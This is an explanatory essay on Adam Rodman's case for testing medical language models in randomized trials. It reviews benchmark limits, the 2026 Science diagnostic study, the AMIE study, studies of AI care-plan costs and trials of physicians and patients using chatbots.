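# Adam Rodman's case for testing medical AI in randomized trials, not only on benchmarks

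## What Rodman argues, and the kinds of evidence he distinguishes

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers usually test their medical ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or cases with a scoring rule, and compare the score with that of other systems or of doctors. The models now match or beat doctors on many of these tests. More than 80% of physicians already use AI tools in their practice, according to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist*, and about 32% of American adults have turned to a chatbot for medical advice, according to Harvard Gazette's *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice?* (2026).

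Adam Rodman practices general internal medicine at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. He also runs the AI programs at the hospital's Shapiro Center for Education and Research and is an assistant professor at Harvard Medical School. He studies how LLMs reason about patients, and he is co-senior author of a 2026 paper in *Science* in which an OpenAI model outperformed physicians on diagnostic cases. He argues that such results are real but do not show that the models improve care. He and his co-authors want to test that in prospective trials, which researchers set up in advance to follow care as it happens.

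Rodman stated this position most precisely in June 2026, in an interview with Narang for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026). He said the *Science* study validated the models' diagnostic performance, which "holds with real clinical data" and is not just a product of test formats such as written cases. But he added that this "does not mean that just deploying it makes a difference in patient care".

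Rodman argues for randomized trials partly because diagnosing from a chart is only part of the work. He told Narang that models are good at integrating information a physician has already gathered and selected, and at taking a patient's history in words. He thinks they are poor at the rest of the investigation, such as examining the patient, hearing hesitation in a voice or calling other people about the case. The use he finds most obvious is for a model to read along and flag cases where the doctor seems to be making a mistake, as a second opinion or an early warning.

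When the *Science* paper came out, Rodman presented it as the answer to a challenge set by a 1959 article in the same journal, which described how one would know that a computer system could diagnose better than people. He said the models can now do it, according to STAT's *As artificial intelligence shows off diagnostic chops*. But STAT also reported his worry that readers would take the experiments, which all used simulated or historical cases, as proof that AI is safe and effective in treating real patients. He told SAN, in *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests*, that he felt "a little bit queasy" about how others might use some of the results, and that no one should conclude from them that "we do not need doctors".

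### From exam questions to patient outcomes

Studies of medical AI differ in how close they are to actual patient care, and Rodman's argument depends on what each kind can establish. He has co-written studies of most kinds.

Exam questions, usually multiple choice, are the furthest from clinical practice. They are cheap to run and have settled answers, and a good score shows that a model can produce medical knowledge when asked. Two problems limit what else the score shows. The first is benchmark saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates one system from another. The second is training-data contamination, when the text a model learned from includes test cases or their answers, so the model may recall an answer instead of reasoning to it.

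Rodman's objection to narrow tests recurs throughout *The State of Clinical AI Report*, a review of the field that he led with three colleagues from ARISE, a research network of Stanford and Harvard. In the foreword, Goh, Rodman and Chen (2026) explain that they wanted to look beyond model performance to how researchers evaluate systems, how clinicians work with them and where risks to patients appear. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, summarizes the findings for Stanford. In one experiment, researchers altered standard exam questions so that the correct option became "none of the other answers". The medical reasoning stayed the same, yet the accuracy of leading models fell, in some cases by more than a third. The drop is consistent with the models having partly recognized familiar answers, but it is not conclusive, since ruling out every option is harder than spotting a right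 one, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The review also cites a survey of more than 500 medical AI studies, of which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

A vignette is a written patient case that a clinician has edited. It tests more than recall, because the model or doctor typically has to produce a plan for what to do next or a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. High scores on vignettes are therefore evidence of reasoning. But the editor has already decided which facts belong in the case, and a doctor with a real patient has to do that alone. Narang notes that cleaned-up cases can make models look better than they would on messy data. Handler similarly reports studies from 2025 in which models performed worse when they had to ask their own follow-up questions or revise a decision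 as details emerged. On tests of reasoning under uncertainty, they performed more like medical students than experienced physicians, and they tended to commit firmly to an answer even when the case was ambiguous. Newer models may do better, and Handler grants that later systems have overtaken many of those in the review.

Retrospective studies avoid the editing that goes into vignettes by using old patient records. Researchers give the model the information that was in the chart at some point during a past visit and check its diagnosis against the one that proved right. The emergency-room part of the *Science* study was retrospective, which justifies Rodman's claim that the model's performance is not an artifact of vignettes. Retrospective studies cannot show an effect on care, because no doctor acted on the model's answer. Diagnostic accuracy also may not be the main thing to measure in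 the emergency room. Narang points out that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and they can do much of that without a final diagnosis.

How well a doctor uses a model's answer depends on the human-AI workflow, meaning who sees what, when they see it, and who decides. Researchers can test a workflow in a randomized trial, which assigns people to an intervention or a comparison by chance so that later differences can be attributed to the intervention. Rodman's ARiSE Healthcare Network runs trials that compare AI alone, a doctor alone, and a doctor with AI. Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025) describes a 2024 study, co-written by Rodman, in which doctors with ChatGPT solved written cases no better than doctors without it, although the chatbot alone did better than both groups.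 Rodman said in the article that learning how to deploy AI in medicine will require a science of its own.

A randomized trial on vignettes can show that access to a model changes what doctors decide on paper, but not that anyone got better, since there are no patients to follow. Even members of the same team do not always call for the same evidence. Peter Brodeur, a co-author of the *Science* study, told Digital Health Insights that it was time to see whether physicians make better decisions with the models than with conventional resources. That is a lower standard than better health, because a trial could meet it without recording any patient's outcome.

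Prospective studies without a comparison group test a system with live patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, a Google system built on the company's Gemini 2.5 models, at a Beth Israel primary care practice between April and November 2025. Rodman was one of the study's leaders, and the paper lists him under both Google Research and the hospital. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to raise with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every chat by screen share, ready to stop it if, for example, the patient seemed at risk of harm, and afterwards corrected any errors with the patient.

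No supervisor had to stop a chat. Of the 100 patients, 98 kept their appointments, and eight weeks later the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in their charts. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included it in 90% of cases, and the top diagnosis on the list was correct in 56%. Evaluators who did not know which plans were AMIE's found no significant difference in quality between its diagnoses and the doctors', but rated the doctors' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective.

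So a closely supervised system could do this job with real patients without obvious mishap. We don't know whether it helped them, because every patient in the study used it and there were no visits without it to compare. The design also makes it harder to compare AMIE with the doctors. In 44 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, they had been able to look at AMIE's output before the visit, and in 57% of those 44 they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so the standard for judging accuracy depended partly on the opinions of doctors who may have read AMIE's list. Google researchers Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that without controlled comparisons the study cannot support quantitative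 claims about efficacy. Google is also working with the healthcare provider Included Health on a randomized study across the United States, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

Rodman argues that medical AI ultimately needs randomized trials that measure patient outcomes. Some trials assign individual patients. Cluster-randomized trials assign groups, such as all the patients of one clinician, so that a doctor doesn't carry habits learned with the AI over to patients in the comparison group. Trials also differ in what they measure. A process measure captures how clinicians gave care, such as the errors in their notes or prescriptions, while a patient outcome is what happened to the patient, such as recovery, failed treatment, hospital admission or death. A tool can reduce errors without changing outcomes if the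 errors were mostly harmless or the illnesses would have passed anyway. A recent trial in Kenyan clinics measured outcomes directly. Even such a trial tests only one model in one setting, and newer models may have replaced that model before the results appear.

Randomized trials of LLMs in medicine are rare. Rudzicz (2026), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*, cites a count in which 19 of 4,609 peer-reviewed papers on LLMs in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025 were prospective randomized trials. Topol observes in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* that AI for reading medical images has been through many randomized trials, so the difficulty of running trials on software cannot fully explain why there are so few for LLMs.

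### Keeping benchmarks, with human judges

Rodman still sees a role for benchmarks. In *When It Comes to Benchmarks, Humans Are the Only Way*, a 2025 editorial in *NEJM AI*, he, Zwaan, Olson and Manrai argue for grounding benchmarks in human validation.

A dispute in the summer of 2026 suggests what human judges add. Spichak reports that Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two specialized products for doctors. A panel of three AI models first judged the answers to 500 questions from existing benchmarks. Peer reviewers objected that the general models had trained on the benchmark answers. The researchers then wrote 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, and physicians ranked the responses without knowing which system had produced them. The general models did better throughout. Rodman, who was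 not involved in the study, found the comparison on the physicians' questions among its most compelling parts.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, also found the evaluation by human judges the most compelling part, but told Spichak that an overall ranking favors general models because they are more fluent and conversational. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. A later preprint, also using blinded physician raters, found OpenEvidence ahead, though the company had helped develop the data collection and had paid the physicians. New questions and human raters deal with contamination, but style and funding can still influence the results, and a doctor's preference for an answer doesn't show whether it would help a patient recover.

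### Advice to patients before the trials are in

Rodman asks for trials, but he also advises the public on how to use chatbots now. Rodman (2026), in *Take It From a Doctor*, an essay for the *New York Times*, called LLMs the greatest tool for empowering patients since the internet, if used appropriately. He suggested that patients remove identifying details from their medical notes, paste the notes in, and ask for three questions to put to the doctor. He also suggested having the chatbot interview them as a doctor would, to help them describe their symptoms. In a radio interview the next month, WNYC's *A Doctor's Guide to AI Medical Advice*, he recommended LLMs for health coaching on topics such as blood sugar, diet and exercise, and called these tasks "very low harm, high potential benefit". He was still advising patients in November, in an interview for Bedford and Lopez's *Harvard physician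 shares how to talk to AI about your health* (2026).

On WNYC, Rodman cautioned against using a chatbot in place of seeing a doctor. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reported that he discourages people from using AI to triage emergencies. On whether to take a drug or accept a treatment plan, his advice in Harvard Health's *AI in healthcare* is "just don't do it". He sorts questions by traffic-light color, with green for safe uses, yellow for uses that need caution or a doctor's involvement, and red for uses to avoid. Preparing for a visit is green in Harvard Health but yellow in his Harvard Gazette interview. New symptoms are yellow, and he advises exploring them with a chatbot only as a first step before talking to a professional.

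The difference in possible harm does much to reconcile the advice with the demand for trials. Claiming that a tool improves care requires evidence that it does, but telling people who already use it which uses are fairly safe requires only good reason to think that mistakes will be small or that somebody will catch them. Preparing for a visit is a good example, since a doctor hears the result soon afterwards. The AMIE study tested something close to it, and the doctors in that study described patients who arrived organized and with a coherent story. Rodman draws a similar line for professional tools. He told Spichak that he did not think anyone expects reference material to necessarily affect patient outcomes. Ghassemi wants the stricter test there too, and calls for research on whether even informative and administrative uses of AI improve health.

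Health coaching is harder to fit in because often nobody checks the answer. Rodman says he would still want to know that his patients were using AI for it. His essay describes a man who wanted to improve his diet and poisoned himself by replacing table salt with sodium bromide, during a period when he was using ChatGPT. Nobody has his chat logs, but the doctors who reported the case found that ChatGPT could list sodium bromide as a possible substitute. Rodman tells the story as a warning about treatment advice, yet the man's question was about food, which Rodman's traffic light marks green.

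Rodman cites a study by Andrew Bean in which models identified conditions very well alone but much worse in conversation with real people. AIhub's *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026) describes results in which patients with a highly capable model did no better at self-diagnosis than patients with none. Rodman's impression of how patients use chatbots comes from the patients who come to see him. He cautions against consulting a chatbot instead of going to a doctor, and he acknowledged on WNYC that he almost by definition does not see the people who do this. By Handler's account, the review Rodman co-led found few studies that track whether patient-facing tools reduce missed diagnoses or improve health over time. His judgment that coaching does very little harm is therefore a clinician's reasonable estimate, which no trial he cites has tested.

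## The 2026 Science study: what high test scores showed and did not show

In 1959 R. S. Ledley and L. B. Lusted argued in *Science* that researchers should judge a diagnostic computer by giving it difficult patient cases. Rodman says the models have now met this challenge. The best-known such cases are the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), in which an expert works through a puzzling case in print before the diagnosis appears. Developers used them to test probability-based programs, rule-based systems and later online symptom checkers. These older programs did so poorly that researchers had little reason to compare them with doctors.

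Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with two OpenAI models in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They gave five sets of written cases to o1-preview, an early version released in September 2024, and a set of emergency-room records to the full o1 model, released that December. Newer models have since replaced both. For the written cases, the physician scores came from earlier studies, including randomized trials of doctors using GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. In the table, attending physicians are fully qualified hospital doctors, and residents are doctors still in specialist training.

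| Written cases | What the researchers scored | o1-preview | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 NEJM conferences | Correct diagnosis anywhere in the list | 78.3% | Lower, on a subset of 101 cases |
| 20 virtual patients from NEJM Healer, a teaching program | Perfect score for written reasoning | 78 of 80 answers | Attendings 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
| 5 "Grey Matters" cases on managing a patient | Median share of points for next steps | 89% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4 |
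| 6 "landmark" diagnostic cases | Median share of points for diagnosis and reasoning | 97% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4 |
| 5 primary care cases | Estimated chance of disease before and after a test | Usually closer to the expert reference | Usually further away, and much more varied |

The results were less uniform than the abstract's claim that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments. On the landmark cases, o1-preview scored an estimated 20 percentage points above doctors using conventional resources. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from just below zero to 41 points. On the primary care cases, the model and the clinicians were both sometimes badly wrong. In a case of possible urinary tract infection, the chance of disease after a positive test was 8.3% or less, according to the expert reference. The model's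 median answer was 90% and the clinicians' was 80%.

The team's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), had made the stronger claim of "superhuman" performance in every experiment. The published version drops the word "superhuman" and adds that o1 did not always improve clearly on earlier models.

### The emergency-room experiment

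The sixth experiment matters most to Rodman's argument because it used real records that had not been edited into teaching cases. The researchers randomly selected patients who came to Beth Israel's emergency room during a two-week period and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The preprint covered 79 patients, while the published paper covers 76 and gives slightly different percentages.

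For each patient, the team took text from the electronic record at three points in the visit. The first was triage, where a nurse decides how soon a doctor should see the patient. At that point the record held little more than age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. The second was the end of the emergency doctor's evaluation, which added the history, examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the doctor's own reasoning. The third was admission, when the ward or intensive care team had written its assessment and plan.

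At each point, o1, GPT-4o (another OpenAI model), and two attending internists read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other internists, Zahir Kanjee and Rodman himself, had already read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. They graded the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. A score of 4 or 5 meant the list included the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

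Rodman was therefore grading an experiment he had helped to design, so the blinding had to work. The researchers used software to convert each answer to a plain ranked list and spell out abbreviations, which might have revealed a human author. An emergency doctor compared 100 of the converted lists with the originals and found one error. When the two graders were asked to guess the source of each list, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. They gave the same score to only 54% of the lists and settled the rest by discussion.

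| Exact or very close diagnosis in the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the percentages correspond to 51 patients for o1, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. The differences were statistically significant at triage and after the emergency doctor's evaluation, but not at admission, where o1 was ahead of the first physician by two patients.

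These results are the basis for Rodman's claim that the model's skill extends to real records. But he acknowledged in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* that the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital.

The high scores later in the visit should be interpreted with care, because by then the record included the treating doctors' thinking. The comparison with the two physicians is fair because they read the same notes. But the 81.6% score at admission does not measure what o1 could have worked out without the ward team's assessment. The triage result depends much less on other people's reasoning.

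### Could the model have remembered the answers?

The emergency records were private, so they are very unlikely to have been in o1's training data. But o1-preview's training data may have included many of the 143 NEJM conferences along with their solutions, because the journal published them between 2021 and September 2024, and the model's main training data ran to October 2023.

To check for this contamination, Brodeur and colleagues compared the model's accuracy on cases from before and after the cutoff. The model included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones. They reported no evidence of a significant difference (P = 0.59), since a gap at least this large would be quite common by chance even if the model were equally accurate on both groups.

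The percentages imply 87 correct out of 109 earlier cases and 25 out of 34 later ones. These counts add up to the overall score of 78.3%, and a standard chi-squared test with a continuity correction gives the reported P value. They also make it possible to work out how large a difference the data allow:

- The observed difference is 79.8 − 73.5 = 6.3 percentage points.
- Its standard error is √(0.798 × 0.202 / 109 + 0.735 × 0.265 / 34), or about 8.5 points.
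- The 95% interval is 6.3 ± 1.96 × 8.5, or about −10 to +23 points.

The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes 20 points, and an advantage that large on the older cases would mean that the model got about one in five of them right because it had seen them before. The test is weak because only 34 cases came after the cutoff. With groups of these sizes, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap were about 25 points or more. The two groups may also have differed in difficulty, which could hide an effect of memorization or look like one.

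In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, took the comparison to mean that contamination is unlikely, but added that only a prospective study would avoid the problem. If "unlikely" means little or no contamination, the comparison is too small to support it.

The model got 25 of 34 cases right among those published after its main training data ended (95% interval roughly 57% to 85%). Memorization may have inflated its score on the older cases, but it cannot be the main reason the model does well.

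The six landmark cases come from a 1994 study of diagnostic computer systems, and researchers have kept them private so that nobody could memorize them. O1-preview's median score of 97% on these cases is therefore also good evidence that it can reason about unfamiliar patients. With only six cases, though, the comparison with doctors is very imprecise.

Researchers can also look for recall by altering a familiar question, as they did in the exam experiment with "none of the other answers". For an NEJM conference, they could change a decisive finding so that a different diagnosis became correct, then see whether the model changed its answer. Brodeur and colleagues do not report such a test. It would be more useful now than in 2024, because a newer model's training text could include all 143 cases, leaving none published after its training cutoff for comparison.

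### Which doctors, and which decision

Much of the news coverage said that AI had beaten emergency doctors, the kind of misreading Rodman had worried about. The experiment compared AI with internists and included no emergency doctors. Kristen Panthagani, a physician completing a residency in emergency medicine, made this objection in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, published in You Can Know Things. She argued that internists seldom work at triage and have less practice listing diagnoses from very little information. NPR corrected its headline and TechCrunch changed its own.

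Panthagani also noticed that the model's advantage disappeared at admission, the stage internists normally handle. That fits her explanation, but there are other possible explanations. In an eLetter to *Science*, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd attributes the model's shrinking advantage to the growing amount of information in the record. The admission notes may also have brought everyone closer to the same answer by stating what the ward team thought. Giving the same 76 triage records to a group of emergency doctors would show how much the choice of specialists mattered, and it would not require a new trial.

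Panthagani's other objection would apply even if the model beat emergency doctors too. When emergency doctors first see a patient, they are mainly trying to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. For chest pain, they will list a heart attack ahead of heartburn, even though heartburn may be more likely. If the final diagnosis is heartburn, a list of five dangerous conditions scores badly in this experiment, although it may have been the right list to work from. She would rather know how often the model misses a deadly condition.

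Brodeur and colleagues also tested whether o1-preview listed the diagnoses a doctor must not miss, which earlier researchers had identified for the NEJM Healer cases. Given only the triage information, the model listed a median of 92% of them. That was not significantly better than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents, though with only 18 usable cases the study could have missed a modest difference either way. The model's clearest advantage was in naming the eventual diagnosis, and the study found no clear advantage in listing the diagnoses that must not be missed, which is closer to an emergency doctor's first concern.

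The experiment also included only patients ill enough for the hospital to admit them, 76 in all, so the results cannot show whether o1 would have raised false alarms about people who could safely have gone home. That gap matters a great deal for a tool used at triage. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told Science Media Centre that the paper also lacks an analysis of where the model fails. Its errors might be concentrated among older patients, for example, or people who do not speak English.

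Brodeur and colleagues concede several of these points. They describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept and accept that diagnosis is often not the main decision in emergency care. They also acknowledge that the study tested only text, whereas doctors also look at scans and notice how distressed a patient sounds, and that clinicians had cleaned up many of the written cases, which may have made the model look more capable than it is.

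The concessions are compatible with Rodman's preferred use, in which a model reads along and warns the doctor about a possible mistake. For that use, how often the model catches something the treating team has missed and how often it interrupts them needlessly matter more than how it compares with two outside internists. Brodeur and colleagues report neither rate, and the second depends on how doctors respond to the warnings.

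### Long answers and extra tests

The largest gap between the model and doctors came from the Grey Matters cases, where o1-preview scored 89% and doctors with conventional resources scored 34%. allenlimd points out that the scoring in these cases works mostly like a checklist. One question, about a patient with unintended weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items. An abdominal scan earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food. Unnecessary tests lose no points, so an answer that lists everything will usually outscore a short answer from a doctor who has decided what matters.

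Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 can also write long answers and scored only 42% on the same cases. Still, the eLetter is right that the 55-point gap is a poor estimate of how much better the model reasons. The doctors' answers came from an earlier study, and those doctors had limited time and patience for typing out every reasonable step. The NEJM Healer scale has a similar weakness, since it measures how well someone documents their reasoning. The emergency experiment is less vulnerable to this objection because each answer listed at most five diagnoses and the doctors answered the same cases for the same study.

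The NEJM conferences show that this scoring can miss what a real patient would have to go through, and how much it would cost, to get the tests a model suggests. The researchers asked o1-preview which tests it would order next and judged the plan correct in 87.5% of cases and helpful in another 11%. One of the helpful plans was for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The model had suggested more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy.

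A study published in *NEJM AI* in October 2026 estimated the cost of this habit. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the presenting information from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. Each system wrote a care plan for each visit, and the researchers priced the tests and referrals at 2026 Medicare rates. The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the treating physicians' plans. Plans from systems built for medicine cost no less than those from general chatbots.

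TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) gives the ratio as 3.2 and reports a range from $209 to $599 across the 20 general-purpose systems. Much of the difference came from the roughly two-thirds of visits where doctors had decided that no test was needed. The AI added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the system. The added tests were often routine blood panels, such as a blood count, thyroid test or cholesterol test. Telling the systems to be careful with money reduced the excess but did not remove it.

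A model could produce plans like these and still score very well on the *Science* study's measures, because a list of diagnoses does not show what care would cost and most of the checklists do not penalize excess. The AMIE study similarly found the doctors' plans more cost-effective than the AI's.

The $97 is an imperfect standard, however, because it comes from physicians' notes, which may leave out something the doctor ordered. The doctors had also seen the patients, which probably helped them decide that a test was unnecessary. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans included care that guidelines recommend and the physician had omitted, so not all the extra orders were wasteful. Some of those omissions may have mattered to the patient, but nobody carried out the AI plans, so the study cannot show whether the additional care would have been worth its cost.

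## Randomized trials of people using AI on written cases

For the *Science* study, researchers entered each case into the model themselves and graded its output. In practice, a doctor or patient has to decide whether to consult the model, give it the relevant facts, judge its answer and act on it. People can make mistakes at any of these steps even when the model is right, and careful users can catch its errors, so a model's score does not predict the score of a person using it. Comparing doctors who already use AI with doctors who don't would not show whether the model made the difference, because the two groups may differ in skill, experience or the cases they look up. Randomly assigning people to work with or without the model avoids that problem.

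### Two trials with GPT-4

Rodman helped run an early trial of this kind in late 2023, which Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They recruited 50 physicians, about half of them residents, through Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess and the University of Virginia. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the reference work UpToDate, and half, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Everyone had an hour to work through up to six cases from the unpublished 1994 set, the same six on which o1-preview later scored 97%.

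For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Rodman and two other physicians graded the answers, with two graders per case, without knowing which group each answer came from. Of the 19 points, 12 were for the findings, three for plausible diagnoses, two for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps. A doctor who listed the findings well could therefore get a high score despite missing the final diagnosis.

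The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. After adjustment, those with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher (95% interval −4 to 8), so a large benefit is unlikely, but a modest benefit or slight harm remains possible. The doctors with GPT-4 were not significantly faster or more likely to get the final diagnosis right.

GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points above the doctors with conventional resources (95% interval 2 to 30). This result got much of the attention, but it did not come from a randomized arm. The researchers refined a prompt, ran it three times on each case and mixed the 18 answers in with the doctors' answers for grading. The doctors had no training in writing prompts, and 14 of the 50 had used an LLM once or never. The gap between GPT-4's 92% and the 76% scored by doctors using it therefore reflects who was operating the model as well as the presence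 of a doctor.

Goh and colleagues suggested that better prompting might close the gap. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not measure why the doctors failed to gain from the model, so this is still a hypothesis. All 22 doctors whose chat logs survived had used GPT-4, so the doctors did not simply ignore it.

The team's second trial was about management, which means deciding on tests and treatment and may have several good answers. For a two-centimeter lung nodule found by accident, a doctor might reasonably order an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to come back, or repeat scans for one with a short life expectancy. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, randomly assigned 92 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 on the five Grey Matters cases. The physicians received each case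 in stages and could not change earlier answers. Panels of specialists and generalists had agreed on the scoring. Rodman had helped write the cases and was again one of three graders, who did not know which group an answer came from.

This time GPT-4 helped doctors, who averaged 43.0% with it and 35.7% without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2). Given the checklist scoring, these are not failing grades. The researchers again ran GPT-4 alone themselves, five times on each case, and it scored 43.7%, almost the same as the doctors who used it. Its lead over the doctors without AI was not statistically significant.

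The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case and wrote more. The published version of the trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), reports that the advantage shrank to 3.7 points after adjustment for answer length. That adjustment is hard to interpret, because using the model may have made the answers longer. A better test, which the paper proposes, would include a third group of doctors told to pause and reconsider without AI. In *Better Together*, the hospital's announcement of the trial (Mitchell, 2025), Rodman said it would be valuable to learn whether the model adds to doctors' reasoning or merely slows them down.

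The paper concludes that access to GPT-4 made little or no difference to harm. Graders judged 4.2% of the answers written with GPT-4 highly likely to cause harm, compared with 2.9% of the others, and the shares that could cause severe harm were nearly identical. The paper therefore does not support the claim in the announcement's subtitle that physicians using chatbots "made safer decisions".

The trials are only weak evidence that GPT-4 helps doctors with management but not with diagnosis, because the interval in the diagnostic trial includes a gain of 6.5 points. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, adds that the trials differed in their tasks, scoring and available information.

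### How users lose correct answers and accept wrong ones

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the study Rodman cites on patients' use of chatbots, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured where correct answers were lost. They asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having symptoms described in everyday scenarios, name the conditions that might explain them, and choose a response, from self-care to an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

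When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversations with participants, the figure fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model. Participants then included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. So people lost some correct answers by leaving out information and more by failing to pick out the right suggestion. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message contained only part of the necessary information.

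People in the comparison group, who had no chatbot, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as people with one. The groups did about equally well at choosing where to seek care. Part of the gap between the participants and the models working alone may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any listed condition matched. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a longer list has more chances to match. The scoring would not explain why people with a chatbot did worse at naming conditions than people without one.

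Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which the people using them in the trial scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with an LLM that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on particular scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. This is strong evidence for testing with human users, although the models date from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions.

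On WNYC, Rodman repeated his advice that patients should have a chatbot interview them. This would address the first of these losses, since an interview could bring out symptoms that a patient would not think to mention. The patient would still have to recognize the right suggestion, and some medical knowledge may help with that. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a trial with 68 students, those with an LLM chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without.

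Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to NEJM Clinician, they gave six invented cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The physicians could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers inserted clinically significant mistakes into the suggestions one group received. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group whose suggestions had no errors.

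Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026) quotes the paper's conclusion that physicians showed "substantial automation bias", a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not eliminate the bias, but it cannot show whether training reduced it. The researchers also chose how many errors to insert, so the trial does not measure how often doctors would meet such errors in practice. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a trained doctor will reliably catch a model's mistakes.

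### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

If doctors fail to use good advice and also accept bad advice, it could matter whether they see the model's answer before or after forming their own. Seeing it first may stop them from looking for alternatives, while committing to a diagnosis first may lead them to dismiss a better one. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), which Rodman co-authored, compared the two orders in 70 physicians. The trial used the same six cases and 19-point scoring as the 2024 diagnostic trial, but the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the doctor's, point out disagreements and comment on each diagnosis.

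Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, compared with 82% for those who answered first and then revised. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference.

Both groups did better than the 75% for doctors using conventional resources alone. That figure comes from the initial answers of the doctors who consulted the AI second. Those doctors are being compared with their own earlier answers, so some of their improvement could come from taking a second look at the case. The comparison with the doctors who saw the AI first is stronger, because doctors were randomly assigned to the two groups.

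Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement since the 2024 trial to how they set up the collaboration. They may be right, but no group in their trial used ordinary ChatGPT. Their doctors also had more experience with AI. About 39% used it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial.

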